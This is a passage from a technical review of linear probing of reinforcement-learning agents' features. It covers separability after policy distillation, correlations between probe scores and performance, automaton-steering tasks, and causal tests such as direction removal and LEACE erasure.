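| Space Invaders | 76.49% (2.37) | 95.47% (1.98) | 18.98 | 2,583 → 1,488 |
| CoinRun | 92.53% (0.41) | 97.19% (0.30) | 4.66 | 1,497 → 1,443 |
| BigFish | 95.49% (2.99) | 97.96% (2.01) | 2.47 | 727 → 460 |
| Jumper | 76.10% (3.43) | 81.15% (2.71) | 5.05 | 2,628 → 2,116 |

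The student's accuracy was higher in all eight games, but the gain varied widely. In Space Invaders, the classifier made about 80% fewer errors on the student's features. In Breakout, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the student's score.

Ignoring more of the screen was not associated with better separation of states. Carnival and Breakout had the largest proportional drops in important pixels but the two smallest gains in accuracy. In CoinRun, the number of important pixels hardly changed, yet the classifier's errors fell by more than half.

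The accuracies are also hard to compare between games, because Guillet and colleagues don't report how often the agents took each action. The CoinRun student mostly runs right and jumps. If one action accounted for 95% of its frames, an accuracy of 97.19% would correspond to a recovery of only 0.44.

Guillet and colleagues took the higher accuracies as a sign that states with the same action lie closer together. A linear classifier doesn't measure closeness, however. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, used a measure that does. For two groups with average features μ₁ and μ₂ and within-group variances σ₁² and σ₂², it is

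(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

and it approaches zero as the groups become compact relative to the distance between them. Two tight groups with a variance of 1 and averages 10 apart score 0.01. Two long parallel strips with a variance of 100 along their length and averages 1 apart score 100. A flat boundary can separate both pairs perfectly.

### Why separation by action is partly built in

A linear output layer guarantees flat boundaries between an agent's preferred actions, however many actions there are, because the agent chooses

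a* = argmaxₐ (wₐ · z + bₐ).

This has the form of a linear classifier with several classes. Suppose the pendulum agent had a single feature z and assigned a value of z to a torque of 2, 0.3 to a torque of 0, and −z to a torque of −2. It would choose 2 when z is above 0.3, −2 when z is below −0.3, and 0 in between.

Fitting a linear classifier to such an agent's own actions therefore means trying to recover its output layer, which already classifies every state correctly. This is true even for an untrained network, because its random action scores are also a linear function of its last-layer features.

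If the labels come from the expert and the features from a student, a high score still mostly confirms that the student learned to imitate the expert. Suppose the student has a linear output layer and picks the same action as the expert in 95% of states. That layer is already a linear classifier with 95% accuracy, so a classifier fitted well to the same features should do about as well or better.

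The experts in this study had a more complicated output. They used C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, designed to predict a probability distribution over possible returns for each action. The network has a fixed list of returns x₁, …, x_N. As *Plasticine* (2025) sets out, it turns one score per return into probabilities. With a linear output layer, the scores are linear in the features, so

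pᵢ(a) = exp(wₐᵢ · z + bₐᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wₐⱼ · z + bₐⱼ).

The value of an action is then the average return under these probabilities, which *ES-C51* (2025) writes as

Q(a) = Σᵢ xᵢ pᵢ(a).

The agent picks the action with the highest Q(a), but Q(a) is no longer linear in z. With only two possible returns, the boundary between two actions would still be flat, because each Q(a) would always increase with the difference between two linear scores. With three or more returns, the boundary can curve.

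For example, suppose the possible returns are 0, 1 and 2, and an action's scores for them are z, −z and 4. The only other action is always worth 1.5.

| Feature z | Value of the first action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.02 | Second action |
| 0 | 1.95 | First action |
| 8 | 0.04 | Second action |

The agent chooses the first action only when z is in the middle of its range, so no single cut-off on z separates the two actions. A linear classifier therefore can't reach 100% accuracy, even though it is predicting the agent's own actions from the layer that produces them.

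The same reasoning applies to the video games, where the experts used Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Guillet and colleagues used the version in *Dopamine*, a software framework by Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018). This version also predicts return distributions, and it omits the dueling architecture and noisy networks, two components of the original Rainbow that would change the final layers.

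The PLS projection, rather than curved boundaries, may be the main reason the Atari experts scored only 70% to 77%. Guillet and colleagues trained the SVM on projected states but don't state how many PLS directions they kept for these games. On the pendulum, keeping three directions instead of 32 lowered the experts' score by 13 points. If the Atari projections also kept only a few directions, the full features might separate the actions much better than these scores indicate.

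The type of output could also favour the student. The training loss for the video games compares the student's action probabilities with the expert's. If the student computes its probabilities from a single linear score per action, its preferred actions are linearly separable by construction, while the expert's need not be. Repeating the comparison with experts and students that have the same kind of output layer would remove this advantage.

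### Two missing comparisons

Guillet and colleagues report no held-out data for the classifier. Testing it on separate episodes would show whether the boundary also works for states that were not used to fit PLS or the SVM. This matters most in the video games, where the networks have 512 features and PLS can separate even random labels if there are too few independent states. Overfitting could raise the expert's score more than the student's. If the student's features respond to fewer inputs, they may vary along fewer directions, which leaves less room to overfit. A held-out test could then widen the gap between the two scores.

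The study also gives no score for an untrained network. On the pendulum, the angle and velocity largely determine the right torque, and both are among the inputs, so a linear classifier might predict the torque fairly accurately from 32 random units. The labels would have to come from a trained expert, because an untrained network's own actions are separable almost by construction. This baseline would show how much of the experts' 91.29% is due to training, though it wouldn't change the difference between student and expert.

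### Did better-separated students generalise?

On the pendulum, separability and performance on new levels both improved as the number of experts grew. The student's average score on new levels eventually matched that of individual experts. But this doesn't show that separability caused the better performance. A new level changes only the extra variables, so a student that ignores them will perform well there regardless of how its features are arranged.

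The Procgen results are a better test, because new levels change the layout, the appearance and the enemies.

| Game | Student's classifier accuracy | Result on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 97.96% | Almost no success |
| CoinRun | 97.19% | Solved more than half of 100 levels |
| Jumper | 81.15% | Almost no success |

BigFish had the highest accuracy of the eight games, but its student failed on unseen levels. CoinRun's accuracy was nearly the same, and its student succeeded on unseen levels more often than not. Guillet and colleagues attribute this difference to the games. An agent can finish many CoinRun levels by running right and jumping as soon as possible, and most of the student's failures came from enemies in its path. BigFish and Jumper have no simple policy that works on every level.

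The BigFish student also scored lower than its experts on their training levels, averaging about 14 points across all of them, while each expert averaged about 30 on its own level. (Experts scored about 2 on levels they had not trained on.) The student's features were more separable than the experts' despite its lower scores. Classifier accuracy weights every frame equally, but a single wrong move at a critical moment can end a game.

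Guillet and colleagues suggest that 50 training levels were too few for BigFish, and note that earlier work needed at least 10,000 to close the gap between training and unseen levels for a single agent. A more direct test of this would be to fit the classifier on training levels and apply it to features from unseen levels, with labels from experts trained on those levels. If accuracy dropped sharply in BigFish but not in CoinRun, that would help explain why only one student generalised.

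### What later work adds

Distillation might also improve separability because imitation is a form of classification. In image classifiers trained for long enough, the last-layer features of each class converge towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Qi and colleagues looked for a similar effect in imitation by training a network to copy a single expert on Lunar Lander, a game with four actions. The network's visual features increasingly clustered by action. A nonlinear network sits between those features and the action, so the output layer doesn't force them to cluster. Because the features clustered with only one expert, imitation itself may account for part of the gains in the video games.

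Qi and colleagues also found that clustered features don't guarantee good performance. In a task where a robot pushes a block to a target, the features clustered by the block's position and rotation relative to the target, but networks with one type of action decoder performed poorly despite similar clustering. Training for clustering still helped when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, it raised the average overlap between block and target from 0.423 to 0.720 for an O-shaped block. On a real robot, it raised successes from 5 to 8 out of 10.

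Agents that learn from reward don't reliably develop such clusters. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, trained agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly. In a small grid world where the agent visited every state equally often, the features of states with the same best action converged to a single point. The same happened in a car-racing game but not in Breakout or Pong. They attribute this to incomplete exploration and the uneven frequency of states and actions in realistic tasks.

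Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) used the same five Atari games in a second study, *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, to test whether new agents would use a student's features. They trained new agents from random weights, with the student's features connected to their output layers. The connections made little difference to learning, and their weights stayed close to zero, so the new agents made almost no use of the features. Starting a new agent from the student's weights worked better, although the benefit depended on the game. In Breakout, it appeared only if the student had imitated a VideoPinball expert, and it was just as large when the student had reached only 75% of that expert's score.

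Distilling a single agent seems to bring little improvement on unseen levels. *Proximal Policy Distillation*, a 2024 study, compared three distillation methods. With the best method, a larger student reached 95% of its teacher's score on Procgen training levels and 104% on unseen ones. The interval for the 104% figure was 98% to 108%, so the student may have done no better than its teacher on unseen levels.

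In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) had more success with mutual distillation. Two agents learn the same Procgen game from their own experience, and each is also penalized when its action probabilities differ from the other's. To compare features, Xie and colleagues froze the layers that process the image and trained a new linear output layer on top of them, using reward instead of labels. They then measured the resulting agent's score on the full range of levels.

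| Game | Features from an agent trained alone | Features from mutual distillation |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.19 | 22.67 |
| Chaser | 2.57 | 6.22 |
| Dodgeball | 0.71 | 4.70 |
| FruitBot | −0.39 | 11.22 |

This test avoids the built-in result because the new output layer is judged by the points it scores, and reproducing an agent's existing choices isn't enough to score well. The test also shows that distillation can produce features that generalise in BigFish. Xie and colleagues trained on 500 levels, ten times as many as Guillet and colleagues, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the agents trained alone had the same 500 levels.

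## Does better separability go with better performance?

The BigFish student had the most separable features in the distillation study, yet it failed on almost every unseen level. One case doesn't show whether separability and performance usually go together. Several groups have therefore trained features in many ways, fitted the same probe to each and compared the probe scores with the agents' results. They found strong correlations, but a researcher can infer much less from them about any single agent.

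### Probing for reward and for an expert's action

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted a quick way to compare pretraining methods, which learn features from recorded play before an agent starts to learn from reward. Fitting a linear probe took them ten minutes, while training one agent on a set of features took 8 to 12 hours, and a fair comparison needs many agents because results vary so much between random seeds.

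They pretrained encoders, the layers that turn screen images into features, on 1.5 million Atari frames from a partly trained DQN agent. They then froze each encoder and fitted two probes. One predicted whether the current state gave a reward, and the other predicted which action the expert, a fully trained DQN agent, took in that state. They fitted each probe on 80,000 frames and tested it on another 20,000. Unlike the Atari benchmark, these probes don't require anyone to find a game's variables in its source code.

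Next, they trained Rainbow agents on top of the same frozen encoders. Each agent had 100,000 steps, about two hours of human play, to learn one of nine games. They reported human-normalised scores,

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score),

so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means human level.

They compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was statistically significant for the reward probe (p < 0.001). Calculated from the nine set-ups in their results table, it is 0.92 with the median game score and 0.93 with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of results. For the action probe, they report only 0.57 with the median and 0.39 with the interquartile mean. The scores in the table give higher values,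 0.63 and 0.53, but with nine set-ups, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

The reward probe's F1 score distinguished weak methods from strong ones better than it ranked the strong ones. Three of the four best set-ups had similar F1 scores of 67.4, 67.7 and 69.0, but their agents' interquartile means were 0.50, 0.83 and 0.58.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, used the same two probes on 11 pretraining methods and 26 games. The rank correlation with the interquartile mean of the game scores was 0.95 for the reward probe and 0.89 for the action probe. With the plain average, the reward probe's correlation fell to 0.63, mainly because the method that Zhang and colleagues had proposed came seventh on the reward probe but had the highest average. Its average was that high because of exceptional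 scores in a few games, including Up'n Down, where it scored 6.7 times the human level.

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) found a similar result in robot manipulation. It probed pretrained visual encoders for the geometry, objects and physical properties of simulated scenes. Probe accuracy correlated strongly with the performance of policies built on those encoders, and predicted it better than earlier measures did.

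The design of the Atari experiments makes a strong correlation between probe scores and performance more likely. Because the encoder stayed frozen, an agent could learn about the screen only through the features the researchers had probed. Lee and colleagues also tried training their best image-only encoder further during play. The interquartile mean score fell from 0.451 to 0.366, but it rose to 0.601 when they also reset the agent's policy layers at regular intervals. All three versions started with the same pretrained features, and therefore the same probe scores.

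The reward probe also needs a label that is suitably hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that if rewarded states look completely different from all others, even a network with random weights may separate them. All methods would then get similar scores, and the differences between them would be noise.

### The sliding-puzzle correlation

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, probed agents that had learned their features while learning the task. The task is the classic puzzle with eight tiles on a 3 × 3 grid, except that the tiles are pieces of a picture. At the start of each episode, the program picks a picture from a fixed pool. A larger pool makes it harder to tell which tile is which, but the rules and the possible arrangements stay the same.

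They trained agents with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and added various methods for improving the features. They measured how many steps each agent needed to reach an 80% success rate, counting 10 million for agents that never reached it. After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe for the arrangement of the tiles. Probe accuracy and the number of steps had a correlation of −0.81, so agents with more accurate probes had generally learned faster. (This is Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

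Much of this correlation comes from the size of the pool. When plain SAC trained on one picture, its probe accuracy was 100% and it needed 0.33 million steps to reach 80% success. With 50 pictures, its probe accuracy was 56% and it never reached 80% success. Larger pools lower probe accuracy and slow learning, so the two measures would correlate across pool sizes even if they were unrelated among agents with the same pool.

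Among the 11 agents that trained on five pictures, the correlation is only −0.28. With ten pictures it is −0.58, or about −0.4 if one uses the different step counts that the paper gives elsewhere for the same agents. Three of the agents with ten pictures had almost identical probe scores:

| Agent, trained on ten pictures | Probe accuracy | Steps to 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with data augmentation | 89.74% | 0.82 million |
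| SAC with contrastive learning | 89.47% | 5.24 million |
| PPO with a pretrained encoder | 89.54% | 9.17 million |

With a single picture, all 11 probes scored above 99.5%, but the slowest agent needed about nine times as many steps as the fastest.

### Why a correlation between methods says little about one agent

The Atari studies average each method's results over several games and random seeds. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual runs, which helps in choosing a pretraining method. But a researcher with one trained agent and its probe score doesn't know how far that agent departs from the average.

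The two measures in the puzzle study also differ in timing. The probe tests an agent's features at the end of training, while the step count measures how long the agent took to become competent. Two agents can end up with similar features after very different amounts of training.

A correlation also doesn't show that improving the features would improve performance. de Oliveira and colleagues trained some agents on the true tile positions instead of pictures. These inputs separate the states perfectly, but SAC needed 0.67 million steps with them and only 0.33 million with a single picture. The researchers suggest that the different network design and the lack of tuning for this kind of input may explain the result.

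Good features on familiar inputs are also a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones. When de Oliveira and colleagues tested trained agents on pictures outside the training pool, success rates were close to zero for nearly every method and pool size. This included agents whose probe accuracy on their training pictures was 100%.

### A task with a known state and a known best score

To see how performance and features relate in individual agents, a researcher needs to know the true state and the best achievable score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, uses tasks in which both are known exactly.

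The agent has to steer a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them according to the symbols it receives. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, how many steps remain and whether the choice is its own, but never the automaton's state. It earns 1 point if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

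In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent earns the point if the total number of 1s is even. The automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. If the agent controls the last step and has kept count, it can always win by choosing 0 after an even count and 1 after an odd one. If the environment controls the last step, the agent wins half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

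For any automaton, one can calculate this optimum by working backwards from the end. If c is the chance that the agent controls a step and δ(q, a) is the state that follows state q after symbol a, the best success rate with r steps left is

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Allchin reports rewards as a share of this optimum. Random play wins half of all parity episodes, which is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the optimum, so a score of 0.67 on this task shows no skill at all.

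The agents were small recurrent networks with 128 units. Allchin fitted a linear probe for the automaton's state to each trained agent's features and tested it on separate episodes. Many of the results are probe gaps, the probe's accuracy minus the majority-class rate, which is the numerator of recovery. To check that the network could track the state, Allchin also trained the same design directly on the state labels. It reached an accuracy of 1.00, so a trained agent's low probe score reflects what it learned rather than the limits of its network.

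### Reward and state often improve together

Agents trained with A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, did not learn to win at parity or to track it. Their reward was 0.66 of the optimum, about the same as random play, and the probe gap was 0.01. PPO agents did better on both measures, with rewards of 0.79 to 0.80 and probe gaps of 0.13 to 0.20.

In another task, the symbols spell a binary number, and the agent wins if the number is divisible by 3. The state is the remainder. A2C again started near random play, with a reward of 0.51 and a probe gap of 0.02. After five times as much training, these rose to 0.95 and 0.34. The same extra training made no difference on parity.

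Allchin also changed the features by giving PPO agents an extra training objective, predicting the true state. With division by 3, where PPO had already learned the state, the reward rose only from 0.94 to 0.97. It rose from 0.72 to 0.98 with division by 5, and from 0.46 to 0.89 with division by 11. These gains are stronger evidence that encoding the state helps than a correlation would be, although the extra objective may also have made learning easier in other ways.

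Even here, agents with similar rewards could have different probe scores. For division by 5, Allchin added a symbol that leaves the state unchanged, so that an agent can stay in a winning state once it reaches one. This raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27. In a separate experiment, an extra signal revealed the state on about one step in ten. The reward was almost the same, at 0.90, but the probe gap was 0.38.

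### Decodable state, poor play

In the task ends_with_1000, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1, 0, 0, 0. The state records how much of this pattern the latest symbols match. PPO agents had a probe gap of 0.62. With five states, the majority rate is at least 0.20, so this gap corresponds to a recovery of at least 0.78. But the agents' reward was only 0.41 of the optimum. The optimum is itself low, at 0.75⁴ = 0.32, so the agents won about 13% of episodes, compared with 6% for random play.

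Allchin calls this a planning gap and contrasts it with a perception gap, in which the probe fails although the network could have held the state. A perception gap occurred in a task based on the checksum in EAN product barcodes, where agents earned 0.18 of the optimum and the probe gap was 0.03. Rewards alone don't distinguish the two problems. In the nine tasks where agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

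Across all the hand-picked tasks, the rank correlation between the reward shortfall and the probe gap was −0.29, much weaker than the correlations between pretraining methods. This may be partly because the scale of the probe gap varies by task. The largest possible gap is about 0.5 for parity and about 0.9 for division by 11.

An agent can play ends_with_1000 perfectly without using the state, which helps explain the planning gap. It only has to choose 1 when four steps remain and 0 on the last three steps, whatever came before. The state therefore isn't task-relevant by the best-action test, and encoding it isn't enough for an agent to win. In addition, the state summarizes only the last four symbols, so even an untrained recurrent network might score well on this probe.

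Allchin tested whether agents used the automaton's state in a similar task, ends_with_101. The test shifts an agent's features along the direction the probe found, as if the automaton were in a different state, and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict. Across five agents trained from different random seeds, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts of the same size. Three of the five agents were more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random one.

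An agent can also play this task perfectly using only the clock, so ignoring the state isn't necessarily a mistake. Allchin therefore uses "planning gap" to mean only that the state can be decoded and the agent plays poorly, not that the agent fails to use the state. The results were more consistent for seven agents that were also trained to predict the state. Changes along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes.

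### Permutation automata

Agents most often failed to learn the state in tasks that are permutation automata, where no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. In parity, for example, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it between "even" and "odd", so an agent that loses count can't recover it from later symbols.

An automaton that records only whether the last symbol was 0 or 1 also has two states, but it is not a permutation automaton, because a 0 always leads to one state and a 1 to the other, whatever the current state. An agent therefore only has to remember the latest symbol.

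Allchin tested how important this property is on 153 new, randomly generated automata with three to seven states, training five PPO agents on each. The state counted as recovered if the average recovery over the five agents was at least 0.5.

| | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
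| 50 other automata | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Agents failed to recover the state in 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. The permutation property is therefore a useful warning sign, though agents can also fail without it. These percentages depend on the mix of automata, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among randomly generated automata.

Agents rarely earned a high reward without recovering the state. Of the 106 automata whose state they did not recover (first column), only two had rewards of at least 0.85, and the median reward was 0.48. Of the 47 automata whose state they did recover, 26 had rewards that high. In these tasks, a high reward was therefore strong evidence that the state was decodable, but agents could recover the state and still earn less.

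An earlier version of the warning sign also used control leverage, a measure of how much an agent can influence the result. That version classified all 15 original tasks correctly. Among the new automata, it labelled 38 permutation automata as easy because of their high leverage, but agents failed to recover the state in 30 of them. Allchin therefore dropped leverage from the rule.

Tests on real checksums and workflows were consistent with the warning sign. Two checksum and divisibility rules taken from software gave permutation automata, and PPO agents had trouble with both. Seven automata built from records of business and hospital processes were not permutation automata, and agents could learn all of them. However, those seven are simplified models, and there are too few of them to show how common the problem is.

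### Why reward may fail to teach the state

Allchin suggests that the problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose an agent chooses a 1 early in a parity episode and the environment later adds a random symbol. The final count is then equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent chose. Unless the agent adjusts its later choices to what has happened, its early action doesn't affect its chance of winning, so the agent can't learn from the reward which action was better.

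The last action affects the reward in opposite ways after even and odd counts, so averaged over both, choosing 0 succeeds as often as choosing 1. The agent can learn the right choice only once its features distinguish even from odd, and the reward gives it little help in learning that distinction.

For permutation automata in general, Allchin proves that the average learning signal for an action with s steps after it is at most

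B√|Q| · (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ.

B is the limit on how strongly one action can change the network's weights, |Q| is the number of states, and c is again the chance that the agent controls a step. The number σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks differences between the states' chances of winning. For parity, σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 and ten steps remaining, the last factor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. For division by 5, σ is about 0.81, so with the same c, the last factor is 0.37 with ten steps remaining and 0.04 with 31.

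The proof assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on the action in question or on any symbol after it. This is true of an agent that acts at random at the start of training, but not always of a trained one. In parity, for example, a trained agent can remember a random symbol and repeat it later, which cancels the symbol's effect. Allchin therefore presents the result as a possible cause of slow early learning, not as proof that agents can't learn these tasks. The result also largely fails to explain the 20 failures on other automata, where early actions continued to affect the outcome.

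### Do the results depend on the probe?

Allchin repeated the measurements on the 153 automata with a small nonlinear probe, with data from random play, and with different thresholds for counting the state as recovered.

| Probe, data and recovery threshold | Not recovered, of 103 permutation automata | Not recovered, of 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, agent's own play, 0.5 | 86 | 20 |
| Nonlinear, agent's own play, 0.5 | 86 | 17 |
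| Linear, random play, 0.5 | 93 | 19 |
| Nonlinear, random play, 0.5 | 93 | 16 |
| Linear, agent's own play, 0.3 | 77 | 9 |
| Linear, agent's own play, 0.7 | 90 | 26 |

The difference between the two kinds of automaton appears in every row. Random play lowered some agents' scores, because their own play had favoured states that made probing easier. In the division-by-5 task, for instance, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

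The probe might have penalised agents for merging states they didn't need to tell apart. To check this, Allchin combined states that had the same value and the same best actions at every stage of the game, then scored the probes again. No automaton changed category. Some unnecessary distinctions remain, because two states that need the same actions with two steps left but different actions with five steps left still count as separate at every stage.

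### A preliminary trial with language models

Allchin also ran a small trial with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024, and calls it a feasibility check. The models received the task as text, with arbitrary words in place of the symbols, and had to choose each action without writing out their reasoning.

Allchin trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to predict the state directly. On the division tasks, recovery was 0.48 to 0.62 for 8-step episodes and 0.13 to 0.25 for 24-step episodes. Models with 14 billion parameters did about as well on the longer episodes as models with 1.5 billion.

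The 3-billion-parameter model then learned from reward in six PPO runs on division by 7, with 8 steps per episode. Five runs came close to the optimum, but none stayed there. Four collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier, mediocre level. One collapsed model earned only 0.06 of the optimal reward, but a linear probe still identified the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 (chance was between 0.14 and 0.20). In another run, two copies of the model saved 15 training rounds apart had rewards of 0.96 and 0.86 but probe scores of 1.00 and 0.46. Across all 11 copies that Allchin saved and probed during training, from three of the runs, the rank correlation between reward and probe score is about 0.05.

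No run achieved a high reward when a probe could not decode the state from the model. The trial was poorly suited to finding such a case, because a probe could already decode the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 before the model had any training on the task.

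## How can one test whether the agent uses what a probe reads?

To test whether an agent uses a variable that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the features while the network is running and see whether behaviour changes as predicted, as Allchin did with the automaton tasks. Three common ways to do this are to remove the direction the probe found, push the features along it, or replace the value along it with one from another state. All three can give false positives and false negatives.

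### A readable variable that the output ignores

Suppose a network for the ball-and-paddle game has two features in its last layer. The first, h₁, is how many columns to the right of the paddle the ball will land, with negative numbers for the left. The second, h₂, is the ball's heading, +1 for right and −1 for left. The network computes

Q(right) − Q(left) = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads the heading perfectly from h₂. But reversing h₂ never changes the agent's move, because h₂ has an output weight of zero. Changing h₁ from 2 to −2 switches the move from right to left.

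The agent may still depend on the heading, because earlier layers could have used it to compute the landing column. Intervening on a layer therefore tests only whether the rest of the network uses the variable from that layer.

### Removing one direction

Let h be the feature vector and w the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The amount of h that lies along w is h · w, and subtracting it gives

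h′ = h − (h · w)w.

For h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h · w is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The new vector has no component along w, so the original probe gives the same answer in every state. In the two-feature network, removing the direction (0, 1) doesn't change the agent's behavior, while removing (1, 0) leaves the agent with no preference between left and right in any state.

*Refit the Probe*, a June 2026 preprint, argues that removing a probe's direction and checking whether performance drops can't establish whether the network uses the variable. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If later layers read the first copy, performance collapses even though the second copy of y remains. If they read the second copy, performance doesn't change even though the network depends on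 y.

The preprint's experiments used five kinds of small network on three tasks: parity, the result of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. These networks learned from correct answers, not from reward. After each removal, a new probe fitted to the changed features showed whether the information was gone. The information almost always remained, with the new probe's accuracy within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, removing the direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but the new probes were as accurate as the original ones. On the other two tasks, removal lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%.

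### Removing everything a linear probe can read

One solution is to fit a probe, remove its direction, fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats the majority rate. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Amnesic Probing* to study BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They removed grammatical properties from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time, because the word itself was visible in the input in this test.

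| Property | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

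A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT's word predictions didn't depend on that information at this layer. They did depend on coarse part of speech, since removing it damaged them far more than removing random directions. The result for dependencies is hard to interpret, because the layer has only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them ruins the predictions.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the network the removed property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so removing dependencies had removed other information too.

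*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. The paper proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average features. This holds for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression uses. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. Let μ be the average of all the features, Σ their covariance matrix and δ the vector of covariances between each feature and the label. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

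h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The term in square brackets measures the features along the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹δ, and the formula subtracts along the first PLS direction, δ. For h = (y, y), the result is (0, 0), so both copies are removed, though identical features require a pseudoinverse in place of Σ⁻¹. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the features least in average squared distance.

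Even with this guarantee, a nonlinear probe may still succeed, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC. Suppose a feature is always 0 for states with one label, and for states with the other it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Its average is 0 for both labels, yet 75% of the time it is higher for a random state with the second label than for one with the first.

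### What repeated removal showed

*Refit the Probe* applied repeated removal to the same small networks, removing at most 100 of the 128 directions. In the table, the loss is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
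| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | – | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On parity and permutations, removing a single direction had suggested that the networks hardly used the information. Repeated removal reversed that result, with losses between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. The bracket results show why these losses should be compared with the losses from removing random directions. More than half of the loss from removing 100 directions would have occurred with random directions too, while nearly all of the loss from removing 32 was specific to the probes' directions.

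Some of these results are weaker than they look. After the LSTM, a recurrent network, had lost almost all its performance, a new probe still had an accuracy of 0.86. As in the (y, y) example, the removal may have destroyed only the copy that the output layer reads. The procedure reliably reduced probe accuracy to chance in only three of the 15 combinations.

One parity network gave the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed from its last layer, a new probe scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Because no later layer could have recomputed the answer, it must still have been there in a form that the new probe did not detect.

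If new probes fail to recover the variable and performance drops much further than when random directions are removed, performance depended on something in the removed part. This could be the variable itself or something correlated with it. In the ball-and-paddle game, a ball heading right lands to the right more often, so erasing the heading also erases some information about the landing column.

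If new linear and nonlinear probes fail but performance holds, the later layers don't need the variable from that layer in the situations tested. If a new probe succeeds, unchanged performance doesn't show whether the network needs the variable. The next frame shows the ball again, so removing the ball's position for a single step may have little effect even if the agent relies on it. The researcher should therefore repeat the removal at every step.

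### Pushing features along the probe's direction

Instead of removing information, a researcher can try to change it:

h′ = h + αw.

The researcher can use the probe's weights to choose α. If the probe predicts the landing column as v · h + b, then w = v/‖v‖, and a push of α along w raises the predicted column by α‖v‖. With ‖v‖ = 0.25, moving the prediction two columns to the right takes α = 8. The researcher should then compare α with the range of h · w in ordinary play. If h · w normally stays between −3 and 3, a push of 8 produces features the network has never encountered, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

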